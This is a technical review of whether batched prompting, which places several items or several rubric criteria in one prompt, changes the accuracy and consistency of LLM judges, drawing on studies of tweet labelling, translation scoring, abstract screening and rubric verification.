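# Does Batched Prompting Make LLM Judges Less Accurate? Evidence of Interference Between Items and How to Test for It

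## What it means to judge several items in one prompt

An LLM judge is a large language model that assigns a score, label or verdict to a text, in place of or alongside a human rater. Batched prompting reduces the cost of running the judge by placing several items in one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. It is usually compared with single-item grading, which uses a separate prompt for each item. Anyone who batches assumes, often without saying so, that the other items in a prompt don't change the verdict an item receives.

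One answer from SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers to science questions, shows how the assumption can fail. The question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the reference answer places the optimum within the range. The student wrote: "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human grade is "correct". In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small model with freely downloadable weights, grade this answer first alone and then in prompts with 24 other answers.

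| How the model received the answer | Verdict | Model's probability for that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | CORRECT | 0.97 |
| Alone, item label renamed | CORRECT | 1.00 |
| Random batch A, 14th of 25 | PARTIAL | 1.00 |
| Batch A, item labels renamed | PARTIAL | 1.00 |
| Batch A, instruction reworded | PARTIAL | 1.00 |
| Random batch B, 15th of 25 | PARTIAL | 0.85 |
| Random batch C, 8th of 25 | CORRECT | 1.00 |

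The model gave nearly every verdict with a probability close to 1, and cosmetic changes to the prompt did not change the verdict, so the two grades were not nearly tied. However, batches A, B and C differ in which answers share the prompt, the order of those answers, and the position of this answer among them, so we can't tell from this example which of these mattered. We also can't tell how often such changes occur from a single item chosen as an illustration. In the same experiments, though, a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions on two of three tasks for five small models.

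### The layout of a batched prompt and the reason for it

A judge of this kind needs no special training. The user writes the criteria into the prompt, and the model applies them to whatever text follows. The appeal is that it is faster and cheaper than human graders, according to a short review of the field in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). According to the same review, a judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. In one study it cites, two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a panel of human raters.

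The batched prompts of Xie and Alanwar have the following form, here in outline for the grading task:

```
What to grade, and the scale:
  0 = incorrect   1 = partially correct   2 = correct
One line of context
c0:  question, reference answer, student's answer
c1:  question, reference answer, student's answer
...
c24: question, reference answer, student's answer
Request: return one JSON object that gives a digit for every id
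```

The whole reply is a single line of JSON (a plain-text format for pairs of names and values), such as `{"c0": 2, "c1": 0, ..., "c24": 1}`. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict on the student's answer even though the line of context in the grading prompt included the sentence "Each answer is graded on its own."

Batching saves tokens because all the items in a batch share one copy of the instructions. Judging N items in batches of k takes N/k model calls instead of N. For 2,000 items in batches of 25, that means 80 calls and 80 copies of the instructions instead of 2,000 of each. The items themselves take up as many tokens as before, so batching saves the largest share of tokens when the instructions are long and the items are short.

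Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) introduced the method in *Batch Prompting* as a general way of using a language model, not specifically for judging. Their prompts opened with K worked examples, which took up most of the tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). If the examples and answers are all about the same length, the share of a call that goes to new answers is 1/(K + 1) for a single item and k/(K + k) for a batch of k. With their twelve examples, this share rises from 8% for one item to 33% for six. They measured up to a fivefold reduction in tokens and time with six items per prompt.

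The paper reported "comparable or even better performance" on ten datasets using Codex, an OpenAI model of that period, but for each dataset it compared single-item prompting with whichever batch size scored best. On that basis, batching lowered accuracy by about 1 point on average. At a fixed batch size of six, accuracy was lower than with single-item prompting on nine of the ten datasets and equal on the tenth, with an average loss of about 6 points. The largest of these drops, from 86.6% to 68.1%, was on a set of addition and subtraction problems. The loss was greater for longer items. When Codex answered questions about tables from a bare list of column names, a batch of six lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 41.3%; when each table came with column types and three rows of data, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 38.0%. Most of these tasks have one right answer that the model must work out, and the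 models are several generations old, so the numbers do not carry over directly to judging. They do show that even in early work, the loss from batching varied with the task and the length of the items.

Providers now recommend batching for judging too. Anthropic's *Content moderation* guide advises customers who do not need real-time decisions to put several messages in one prompt. Its template wraps each message in a numbered tag and requests a JSON object that lists only the messages in violation, so a message the model overlooked looks the same in the output as one it cleared. The guide adds that larger batches may lead to "a slight decrease in quality" and that finding the best size takes some experimentation.

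### Other things that go by the name of batching

The word has two further meanings in this field, and neither involves a shared prompt. One is easily confused with batched prompting because Anthropic uses the same phrase for both. Its moderation guide describes a multi-message prompt under the heading "Consider batch processing", while its *Batch processing* page documents a discounted service to which a customer submits up to 100,000 requests together, for results within 24 hours at half the normal price. Each request is still a separate prompt, and Anthropic states that it processes them independently. OpenAI's *Batch API* offers the same discount and turnaround. A judge that runs through such a service with one item per request is doing single-item grading, but a user can also send batched prompts through it and get both savings.

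The other meaning of batching is that a provider's server computes replies to many users' requests at the same time, which keeps its processors busy. At every step, a scheduler checks for finished requests and replaces them with waiting ones, according to Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* documentation. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching* (2025) explains that the prompts may even be joined into one long sequence, but a mask blocks every interaction between tokens from different prompts.

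The size of the server's batch can still have a small effect on replies, although no information passes between requests. Computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and the number of requests on the server can change that order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason the same prompt can produce different replies even when the model always picks its most probable token. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found in one measurement that running a prompt alone instead of in a server batch of 50 changed the most probable next token for 1.0% of prompts. Xie and Alanwar generated identical batched prompts one at a time, which changed 0.5–2.1% of their judges' decisions on grading and on a harm-rating task. Any test of batched prompting has to allow for noise of this size, although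 the noise is much smaller than the effect of a new random batch of items.

Two related practices, criteria batching and comparison, also put more than one thing in a prompt. In criteria batching, the judge checks one answer against several criteria in a single call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) studies this case, with judges that return true or false for each line of a rubric. Because the verdicts concern the same text, some dependence between them may be legitimate. For comparison, *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes pointwise evaluation, in which the judge scores a single response, from pairwise evaluation, in which it picks the better of two, and listwise evaluation, in which it orders a whole set. In a pairwise or listwise task, the other responses are supposed to affect the result. Batched prompting, as this report uses the term, keeps the pointwise task and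 only puts several items in the same prompt, so the grade for the student's answer about the range of tolerance should not depend on the other students' answers.

### How one item can affect the verdict on another

Nearly all current judges are decoder-only models, which produce text one token at a time. Each token depends only on the prompt and the text the model has already written. With a batched prompt, the model reads all the items before it writes any verdicts. By the time it writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, it has processed all 25, including the thirteen that come later, and written eleven verdicts.

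In symbols, let x stand for the texts of all k items and y₁, …, y_k for the verdicts in the order of writing. With the instructions fixed, the probability of the whole reply is a product with one factor per verdict:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(y_t \mid x,\; y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The factor for item t contains the texts of the other items and the verdicts on the items before it. Xie and Alanwar call these the text channel and the verdict channel. Only the text channel can affect the first verdict in a batch, since no verdict precedes it. Cheng and colleagues had already suspected something like the verdict channel in 2023. They found that grouping similar items or dissimilar items worked no better than grouping at random, and guessed that mistakes in the early answers spread to the later ones.

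Dependence between items is possible but not inevitable, because a model could in principle learn to ignore everything in the prompt except the instructions and the item it is judging. Such a judge is separable, meaning that its verdict on an item does not depend on the item's neighbours (the other items in the prompt), their order, or the item's own position. Formally, let Yᵢ(c) be the verdict on item i in context c, where the context consists of the item's neighbours, their order, and the item's position. A separable judge has Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every item i and any two contexts c and c′. A judge is therefore not separable if its verdict on even one item differs between two contexts. Qwen3-4B's verdicts differ in this way between batches A and C, so it is not separable, provided that server noise did not cause the difference.

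Cross-sample interference is a narrower term, meaning a change in the verdict on one item caused by the other items in the prompt or the verdicts on them. A judge that marked the last item in every batch one grade too low, regardless of what came before, would not be separable, but it would show no cross-sample interference. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because reordering the items could average out an error that depends only on position.

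Separability can also hold for decisions even when it fails for scores. Many applications turn scores into yes-or-no decisions using a decision threshold, the lowest score that counts as a yes. If a review needs at least four stars to count as favourable, a change from five stars to four doesn't affect the decision, but a change from four to three does.

### Measuring agreement and measuring change

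Most studies of batching measure how well the judge agrees with human labels, but they use different metrics. Suppose people have labelled 10 of 100 comments as harmful. Judge A flags 8 of the 10 harmful comments and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Judge B flags nothing.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of items on which judge and human label agree | A: 89%. B: 90% |
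| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy within each human category, averaged over the categories | A: (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%. B: 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | (Observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), with chance worked out from how often each side uses each label | A: (0.89 − 0.764)/(1 − 0.764) = 0.53. B: 0 |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that a random harmful item has a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half | Harmful items score 3 and 1, harmless items 2 and 0: three of four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |
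| Rank correlation | Match between two orderings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | Humans rank four essays P, Q, R, S and the judge P, R, Q, S: five of six pairs agree, so Kendall's tau, a common version, is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless judge higher because harmless comments are so common. Balanced accuracy and kappa correct for this. AUROC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't require a threshold, but they also don't detect a uniform shift. A judge that scored every essay one point too low would have a perfect rank correlation while disagreeing with the human grade every time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) added kappa to its tests of LLM judges because high correlation did not guarantee human-like judgement. In that study, 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. The average kappa among the human annotators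 was 0.801 on 1,994 items, and 27 of these 36 models had a kappa within or above the human range.

All five measures need human labels, and each condenses a whole set of verdicts into one number. The flip rate is instead the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions, such as single-item grading and batches of 25, or two partitions (a partition is one complete assignment of all items to batches). If 12 of 100 comments change from harmless to harmful or the other way round, the flip rate is 12%. Because the calculation uses no human labels, it works on unlabelled items but cannot show which of two verdicts is right.

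A flip rate also means little without a baseline, since some verdicts change under alterations that should not matter. The baseline flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the user renames the item labels, rewords the instruction or repeats the run. The verdict on the student's answer from SciEntsBank changes between batch A and batch C but not between batch A and its relabelled copy, so it adds a flip to the first comparison but not to the baseline.

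## Accuracy against human labels as the batch grows

The simplest way to test batching is to judge the same items at several batch sizes and compare agreement with human labels. For short texts and simple labels, the results are more favourable to batching than those of Cheng and colleagues in 2023. For longer and more detailed judgements, agreement can fall by more than half when the prompt contains two items instead of one.

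### Tweets in batches of up to 1,000

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation. Two trained research assistants had coded the tweets on four variables: whether a tweet is relevant to content moderation, whether it treats moderation as a problem or a solution, its stance on Section 230 (the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post), and its topic. Each prompt asked about one variable and used one of nine batch sizes, from 1 to 1,000 tweets.

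Six of the eight models lost less than 2 points of accuracy between single-item grading and batches of 100, while token costs fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the least, never more than 1.1 points at any batch size. The Google and Alibaba models had lost 3–4 points at batches of 1,000. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two small OpenAI models, lost 27–36 points in batches of 250 or more. The program that extracted the labels couldn't read many of their replies, so part of that loss may be missing labels rather than wrong ones. GPT-5-nano's accuracy was already falling at five tweets per prompt. Unlike the other models, these two ran with hidden reasoning and some randomness in word choice, because OpenAI does not let users turn either off. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of these settings from the weakness of the models.

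The effect of batch size differed across the four variables. By 1,000 tweets per prompt, most models had lost 5–9 points on relevance and 2–5 points on problem or solution. Results for stance were erratic throughout, partly because only 35 of its 783 tweets were "in favor". Several models classified topic more accurately in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets showed the model the mix of topics, which helped it place the boundaries between categories. If that is right, the improvement is itself a form of cross-sample interference.

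A prompt also grows when the user asks more questions about each item. With 25 tweets per prompt, Pipal and colleagues raised the number of variables to label for each tweet from 1 to 4, 10 and 25. They scored only the original four, and the rest were plausible extra tasks such as detecting sarcasm. With up to 10 variables, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy with one variable. With 25, seven models lost 1.6–6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5.

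To test whether the longer prompt caused the loss in accuracy, Pipal and colleagues wrote a control prompt with only the four original variables and padded it with background text on content moderation to match the length of the 25-variable prompt, about 5,700 tokens before the tweets. All eight models did as well on it as on the short four-variable prompt, so the researchers conclude that the number of tasks causes the loss, not the length of the prompt. The control does rule out the length of the instructions, but it doesn't show what happens when the extra text consists of more items to judge, because the padding required no judgments. The replies also differed in length, since 25 variables for 25 tweets require 625 labels and the control required 100.

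The design has other limits. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once, kept that order for every condition and ran each condition once, so the results do not show how much accuracy would vary with different neighbours. At the largest batch sizes, the figures for stance and topic rest on one or two model calls. All the texts were short, in English and on one subject. The study measured accuracy, with F1 scores as a check, but did not count how many labels changed. Pipal and colleagues argue that the loss from batching is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6–21%, but the two figures measure different things. Disagreement between coders includes every tweet on which the two differ, whereas a 2-point loss in accuracy is the share of labels that batching makes wrong minus the share it corrects.

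### The same batch size can help one model and hurt another

Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, varied both the prompt and the batch size. Two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the titles of US Congress bills by policy topic and labeled survey answers about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. Each task had eight prompts, with and without label descriptions, extra notes and worked examples. The following comparison uses their accuracy figures for one and ten items per prompt.

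| Model | Task | Prompts for which ten items beat one | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bill topics | 8 of 8 | +0.1 to +2.1 |
| GPT-4o | Emotional or neutral | 2 of 8 | −5.0 to +5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Bill topics | 1 of 8 | −2.2 to +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Emotional or neutral | 8 of 8 | +2.0 to +26.3 |

Batches of ten made GPT-4o more accurate on the bills and usually less accurate on the survey answers, while Gemini showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy also depended on what the prompt included. When Gemini received label descriptions, notes and examples, its accuracy on the bills was 77.1% with 1 title per prompt and 76.4% with 1,000. With label descriptions alone, it fell from 75.2% to 63.6% over the same range.

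Gunes and colleagues conclude that one item per prompt is usually not the best choice, because some other batch size scored higher in more than half of their configurations for the bills. This is weak evidence because they compared five batch sizes, so single-item grading would come first only a fifth of the time if batch size made no difference.

In one case from their tables, the overall score improved while the judge got much worse at finding the rarer category. The prompt described the two labels, neutral and emotional, and added a note that about 75% of the answers should be neutral and that the model should aim for a similar distribution. When the batch size went from 1 answer to 300, Gemini's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.5%, but its recall for emotional answers (the share of them it found) fell from 90% to 43%. The published figures imply that humans labelled about 24% of the answers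 emotional, while Gemini applied that label to about 40% when it judged each answer alone and about 12% in batches of 300. Gemini went from using the label far too often to using it far too rarely, and its accuracy still rose because most answers are neutral. The note may have contributed, because a model can only aim for a distribution across a whole batch, and to do so it has to let the other answers influence each verdict.

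### Scoring translations

The largest losses in accuracy come from a task in which the judge has to write more than a label. *BatchGEMBA* (Larionov and Eger, 2025) adapts an existing prompt that asks a model to find and classify translation errors. It compares the resulting scores with human ratings using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

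| Model | 1 per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (English–German only) | 0.613 | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.269 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.342 | 0.304 |
| Mistral Small | 0.271 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| Phi4 | 0.349 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| CommandR7B | 0.233 | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Every model's agreement with the human scores fell at two translations per prompt, and the three open models lost more than half of theirs. Unreadable output does not explain the fall, because at most 0.3% of GPT-4o's replies had formatting errors. A uniform change in strictness does not explain it either, because Pearson's correlation ignores uniform shifts. At 16 translations per prompt, GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with the human ones. This result is extreme enough to suggest that the model may have attached some of its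 error lists to the wrong translations, which would destroy the correlation but leave the format intact.

The translation results probably differ from the tweet results because each translation took more work. The models had to give each tweet only one label, but they had to list the errors in each translation, and the English–German texts were whole paragraphs. Cheng and colleagues also saw greater losses with longer items. All five models are now old, and none of these studies repeated the translation test with newer ones.

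Larionov and Eger also trained a small model to shorten the texts before batching. Shortening raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.384 to 0.548 at four translations per prompt, but lowered it from 0.269 to 0.189 at eight. The other models showed no consistent benefit.

### Finding the few relevant abstracts

In a systematic review, researchers screen hundreds or thousands of abstracts to find the few studies that meet their criteria. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 790 references, 93 of them relevant, from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. They used batches of 1 to 790 references and ran each model ten times at each batch size. They reported sensitivity (recall), the share of relevant references that the model identified, and specificity, the share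 of irrelevant references that it rejected.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of at least 0.99 at every batch size below 790 and 0.98 with the entire set in one prompt. GPT-5 stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 up to 200 references but could not produce a valid table at 400. GPT-5 mini's sensitivity fell from 0.99 at 100 references to 0.88 at 200 and 0.48 at 400, so it missed about 11 of the 93 relevant references at 200 and about 48 at 400. Accuracy understates this drop. At 400 references per prompt, GPT-5 mini was right about 87% of the time, but a judge that rejected every reference would have been right 88% of the time.

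Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with one reference per prompt, with a sensitivity of 0.85 compared with 0.98 at 200 references. This may be because the users instructed it to include any reference from the same study as one it had already included, which it cannot do when it sees one reference at a time. The rule could matter here because the relevant references were reports of only 53 trials, including protocols and secondary analyses. Since the users asked for some decisions to depend on other items, a gain from batching need not mean that the model judged each abstract better on its own merits.

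The confidence intervals in this study are narrow, and at 100 references per prompt the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's sensitivity runs from 1.00 to 1.00. However, Fagerberg and colleagues kept the references in one fixed order through all ten runs. The intervals cover the randomness of repeated runs and leave out any variation from different neighbours or a different set of abstracts. Results from other reviews suggest that this variation is considerable. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), batching changed the F2 score of a Llama model by anything from −0.101 to +0.096 across five reviews. (F2 combines recall with precision, the share of selected items that are truly relevant, and gives recall more weight.)

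### Verdicts that never arrive

A whole batched reply can fail, and a score computed only from the returned verdicts omits that failure. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), F1, which weights precision and recall equally, stayed at 82–83% as batches grew from 10 to 50 items, while the share of items without any prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5%. If the missing predictions had counted as errors spread evenly over the items, recall at 50 items could have been at most 58.5% and F1 at most 74%. The reported F1 must therefore cover only the items that received predictions. Fagerberg and colleagues also excluded runs that still had no valid output after three attempts, and they note that this may make models near their limits look better than they are.

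Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran five freely downloadable models on 34 political science classification tasks, with one and with ten items per prompt. Going from one item to ten changed each model's average F1 by between −0.025 and +0.010 when unusable output was counted as wrong, and the range was almost the same when it was left out. These average changes are small, but the failures were concentrated in a few combinations of model and task. Gemma 4 26B returned unusable output for 72% of a set of Mexican freedom-of-information requests, each of which needed seven labels. In a separate check on news stories about protests, GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model, failed on 68% of items in batches of ten and 40% in batches of twenty. With one item per prompt, only 0.064% of all outputs in the benchmark were unusable. Long coding instructions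 were common in the worst cases, and Hilbig advises against aggressive batching with them unless the program can retry failed calls.

### How large a loss could 100 film reviews miss?

Qu, Madden and Li (2026) make the most confident case for batching in *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, a workshop paper at VLDB, a database conference. They had Gemini-3-Flash decide whether each of 100 film reviews was clearly positive. Accuracy stayed at 0.9 from 1 to 100 reviews per prompt, while total running time fell to about 7% of the original. Across five models and five tasks, they report "no measurable accuracy loss" and recommend batching by default, with eight items per prompt.

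They give no confidence intervals, and 100 reviews are not many. At an accuracy of 0.9, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} \approx 0.059,$$

or about 6 points either way. Qu and colleagues used the same reviews at every batch size, so chance differences between samples of reviews do not blur the comparison. The uncertainty about the difference depends instead on how many verdicts switch between right and wrong. If ten did so, five in each direction, accuracy would be identical and the margin for the difference would again be about 6 points. The flat line is thus compatible with a true loss of 5 points, more than twice the 2-point limit that Pipal and colleagues treat as safe. The evidence is thinner still for the paper's search through scientific abstracts, where only one of the 100 documents was relevant. A judge that finds this document and wrongly selects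 one other has an F1 of 0.67 instead of 1.

### Where accuracy holds, and what a flat curve leaves open

When assigning one simple label to each short text, most of the commercial models kept their accuracy up to about 100 items per prompt. Small models lose accuracy at smaller batch sizes. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on sorting news articles by topic and found that accuracy was roughly stable below 16 articles per prompt, then dropped steeply, most of all for the 4-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was stable only up to about eight problems per prompt. When the judge had to list the errors in a translation, accuracy fell with just two items per prompt. No batch size is safe in general, and a size that works for one task is weak evidence that it will work for another, even with the same model.

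Even if accuracy stayed flat as the batch grew in a large sample, that would not show that a judge is separable, because the verdicts that batching spoils can be offset by others that it corrects. Pipal and colleagues, Fagerberg and colleagues and others who kept a single order never put an item into two different batches of the same size, so they could not have seen its verdict depend on which other items were in the batch. Where researchers did look at individual decisions, changes in overall accuracy did not match changes in those decisions. In one of the five reviews in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, batching raised F2 from 0.37 to 0.46 even though it made 85 verdicts worse and only 29 better. Xie and Alanwar found that, on the two tasks where a new random batch changed more than a tenth of decisions, AUROC in batches of 25 differed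 from single-item grading by only −0.033 to +0.010.

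## Checking several criteria for one answer in a single call

With criteria batching, the prompt holds only one text, so cross-sample interference cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The remaining explanation is that the judge has to make several decisions in one reply, so it may reason less about each one or miss evidence that it would have found when checking a single criterion.

The verdicts can also affect one another. A judge that has just marked an answer as accurate may be more likely to mark it as clear. Psychologists call this a halo effect in human raters. But some verdicts should depend on each other, since a reply that mentions no dose cannot state the correct dose.

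The savings also differ, because the criteria share the text as well as the instructions. Checking five criteria against a 49,000-token text takes about 245,000 tokens of text in separate calls and 49,000 in a single call. Batching criteria therefore saves the most when the text is long, but the largest losses in accuracy have also appeared with long texts.

### Research reports and coding records

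*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 pairs of a text and a criterion. Two groups of annotators independently marked whether each text satisfied its criterion. They agreed on 90.4% of pairs, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The texts are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, which average about 49,400 tokens and include every message, tool call and file edit. One criterion requires the agent to read a file before editing it, so the judge has to find each edit and check whether the agent had already read that file. In one record, the agent edited a file that it had created but never read, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrongly marked the criterion as satisfied.

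Peng and colleagues tested batching with six judges on a fixed 20% of the benchmark. They calculated balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criteria and averaged the results. The table shows the change in this average, in points, compared with checking one criterion per call.

| Judge | Reports: 2 per call | 3 | 4 | Coding: 2 per call | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
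| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.7 | −3.6 | −1.5 | −9.5 | +6.6 | −15.4 | −21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.8 | +2.3 | +0.8 | +8.2 | −2.8 | −8.9 | −18.7 |

On the reports, most changes are losses, but they are small and do not grow steadily with the number of criteria per call. Five judges lost 2.6–6.5 points with three criteria and only 0.8–1.9 with four, which would be odd if each extra criterion did harm.

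On the coding records, the average loss in accuracy is 6 points with two criteria per call, 13 with three, 20 with four and 25 with five. With four or five criteria, every judge lost accuracy, and eleven of the twelve losses were larger than 15 points. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the judge having to make several decisions about a long record in which the relevant steps are scattered. That is plausible, but the two kinds of text differ in more than length, and the experiment did not compare short and long coding records.

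### How much one verdict weighs

The subset is small. It holds about 323 report items and 169 coding items, and the human label is "not satisfied" for only about 29 of the coding items. From the published category shares, the coding items divide into 64 on the requested task, 64 on rules, 23 on tool use and 18 on planning. Each category makes up a quarter of the score, and each of the two human labels makes up half of its category. One changed verdict therefore moves the overall score by

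$$\frac{100}{4 \times 2 \times n} = \frac{100}{8n} \text{ points},$$

where n is the number of items in that category with that label. If unsatisfied items are spread evenly, about three of the 18 planning items are unsatisfied, and a changed verdict on any of them moves the score by 4.2 points. A changed verdict on a satisfied item in one of the large categories moves it by about 0.2. GPT-OSS-120B went from −9.5 points with two criteria to +6.6 with three, and about five verdicts on rare items could produce that swing. The numbers may be smaller still, because the results are sorted by how many criteria a call actually contained, and a given column may cover only part of the subset.

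On the same subset, asking the judges to be stricter or more flexible changed their coding scores by between −9.2 and +11.8 points, so a single change of that size in the table means little. With four and five criteria, the scores all fell, mostly by more than that. But all six judges graded the same few unsatisfied items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate samples would be.

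The largest losses may also have causes other than poor judgement. On the full benchmark, with one criterion per call, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 score 81–84 on coding. If they started near that level on the subset, their worst results are close to 50, the score expected from random guessing. A judge that marked every criterion as satisfied would also score 50. So would a judge whose replies were all unreadable, because Peng and colleagues replace verdicts they cannot extract with random ones. One unreadable reply can therefore add five random verdicts when a call covers five criteria, but only one when it covers a single criterion.

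### Five criteria per call on shorter texts

A larger comparison with human labels found no general loss of accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had three inexpensive commercial judges give about 5,000 verdicts on 1,021 texts, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric (the list of criteria) in one call. The whole-rubric calls averaged 4.9 criteria, about the same as the largest batches on the coding records. However, the texts were much shorter, and included chemistry answers, chatbot replies, learners' essays and turns of dialogue.

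| Judge | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric, in points (95% interval) | Change without the learners' essays | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed when the whole-rubric call was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) | −0.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 (+0.5 to +2.3) | −0.7 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.4) | +1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

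The gains for Luna and Gemini come from the essays, which both had scored far more harshly than the human raters did. With the whole rubric in the prompt, they scored somewhat more leniently, and Luna's accuracy on the essays rose from 14% to 20%. Without the essays, none of the three changes is distinguishable from zero. Accuracy fell on particular sets of texts, such as by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions.

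Accuracy was similar, but switching to the whole-rubric call changed more verdicts than repeating the same call did. Rao and Callison-Burch made the repeat calls for about a tenth of the texts, and on those the difference was 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. They ran the two methods eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have contributed.

The judges did reason less per criterion when they received the whole rubric in one call. Compared with separate calls, Luna used about half as many reasoning tokens in total, and the other two used about a third fewer, for the same number of verdicts. On these texts, the reduction did not consistently lower accuracy, perhaps because much of the reasoning in separate calls went over the same short text again. The number of criteria alone therefore does not explain the losses on coding records.

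Judging one criterion per call took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, because most of the cost was output, and the judges wrote a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. Providers give a discount when many prompts open with the same words. The single-criterion prompts put the criterion before the text, and putting the text first would have let more of each prompt qualify.

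### A benchmark that favours separate calls

One other study found large losses in accuracy on short texts. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges could tell whether chatbot replies had followed instructions. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with all of them in one call. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. Both judges explained each verdict before giving it, but the gaps were about as large without the explanations.

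Pan and colleagues built their benchmark in a way that inflates this difference. Four models first judged all the criteria for a reply in one pass, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The models then judged those criteria one at a time. Where they now agreed, their shared verdict became the correct answer, and two other models settled the remaining cases or dropped them. The gap is inflated because every criterion in the benchmark had produced conflicting verdicts in the single pass, and many of the labels come from judging criteria individually. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160, so the labels are reasonable, but the benchmark still leaves out the criteria on which the models first agreed. The 7–12 point gap is therefore a better estimate of the loss on difficult criteria than of the loss a user should expect on a whole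 rubric.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites a study by Huynh and colleagues in which using a separate call for each criterion tended to improve agreement with human labels on essay scoring and instruction following.

### A small judge becomes more lenient

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tests two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, on medical and scientific answers written by two small models, which makes eight combinations of judge, writer and subject. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. It also made the judges less consistent when they repeated the same call, again in seven of the eight.

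The correct answers in this study are majority votes of three stronger models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2), not human labels. A fall in accuracy therefore means the judge agreed less with those models, one of which is in the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. Whether the judge also agreed less with people is unknown.

Qwen2.5-3B returned "true" more often when it received all the criteria together. The increase appeared throughout the list but was much larger for early and middle criteria than for those near the end. The judge therefore correctly marked more of the met criteria as true, but also wrongly marked more of the unmet ones as true. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

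Part of this leniency may come from the prompts. The prompt for a single criterion includes three worked examples, all with the verdict "false". The prompt for the whole list has a sample reply with the verdicts true, false and true. Such examples could easily bias a small model. That would explain the overall shift better than its weakening towards the end of the list, but a clean test would have used matching examples in both prompts.

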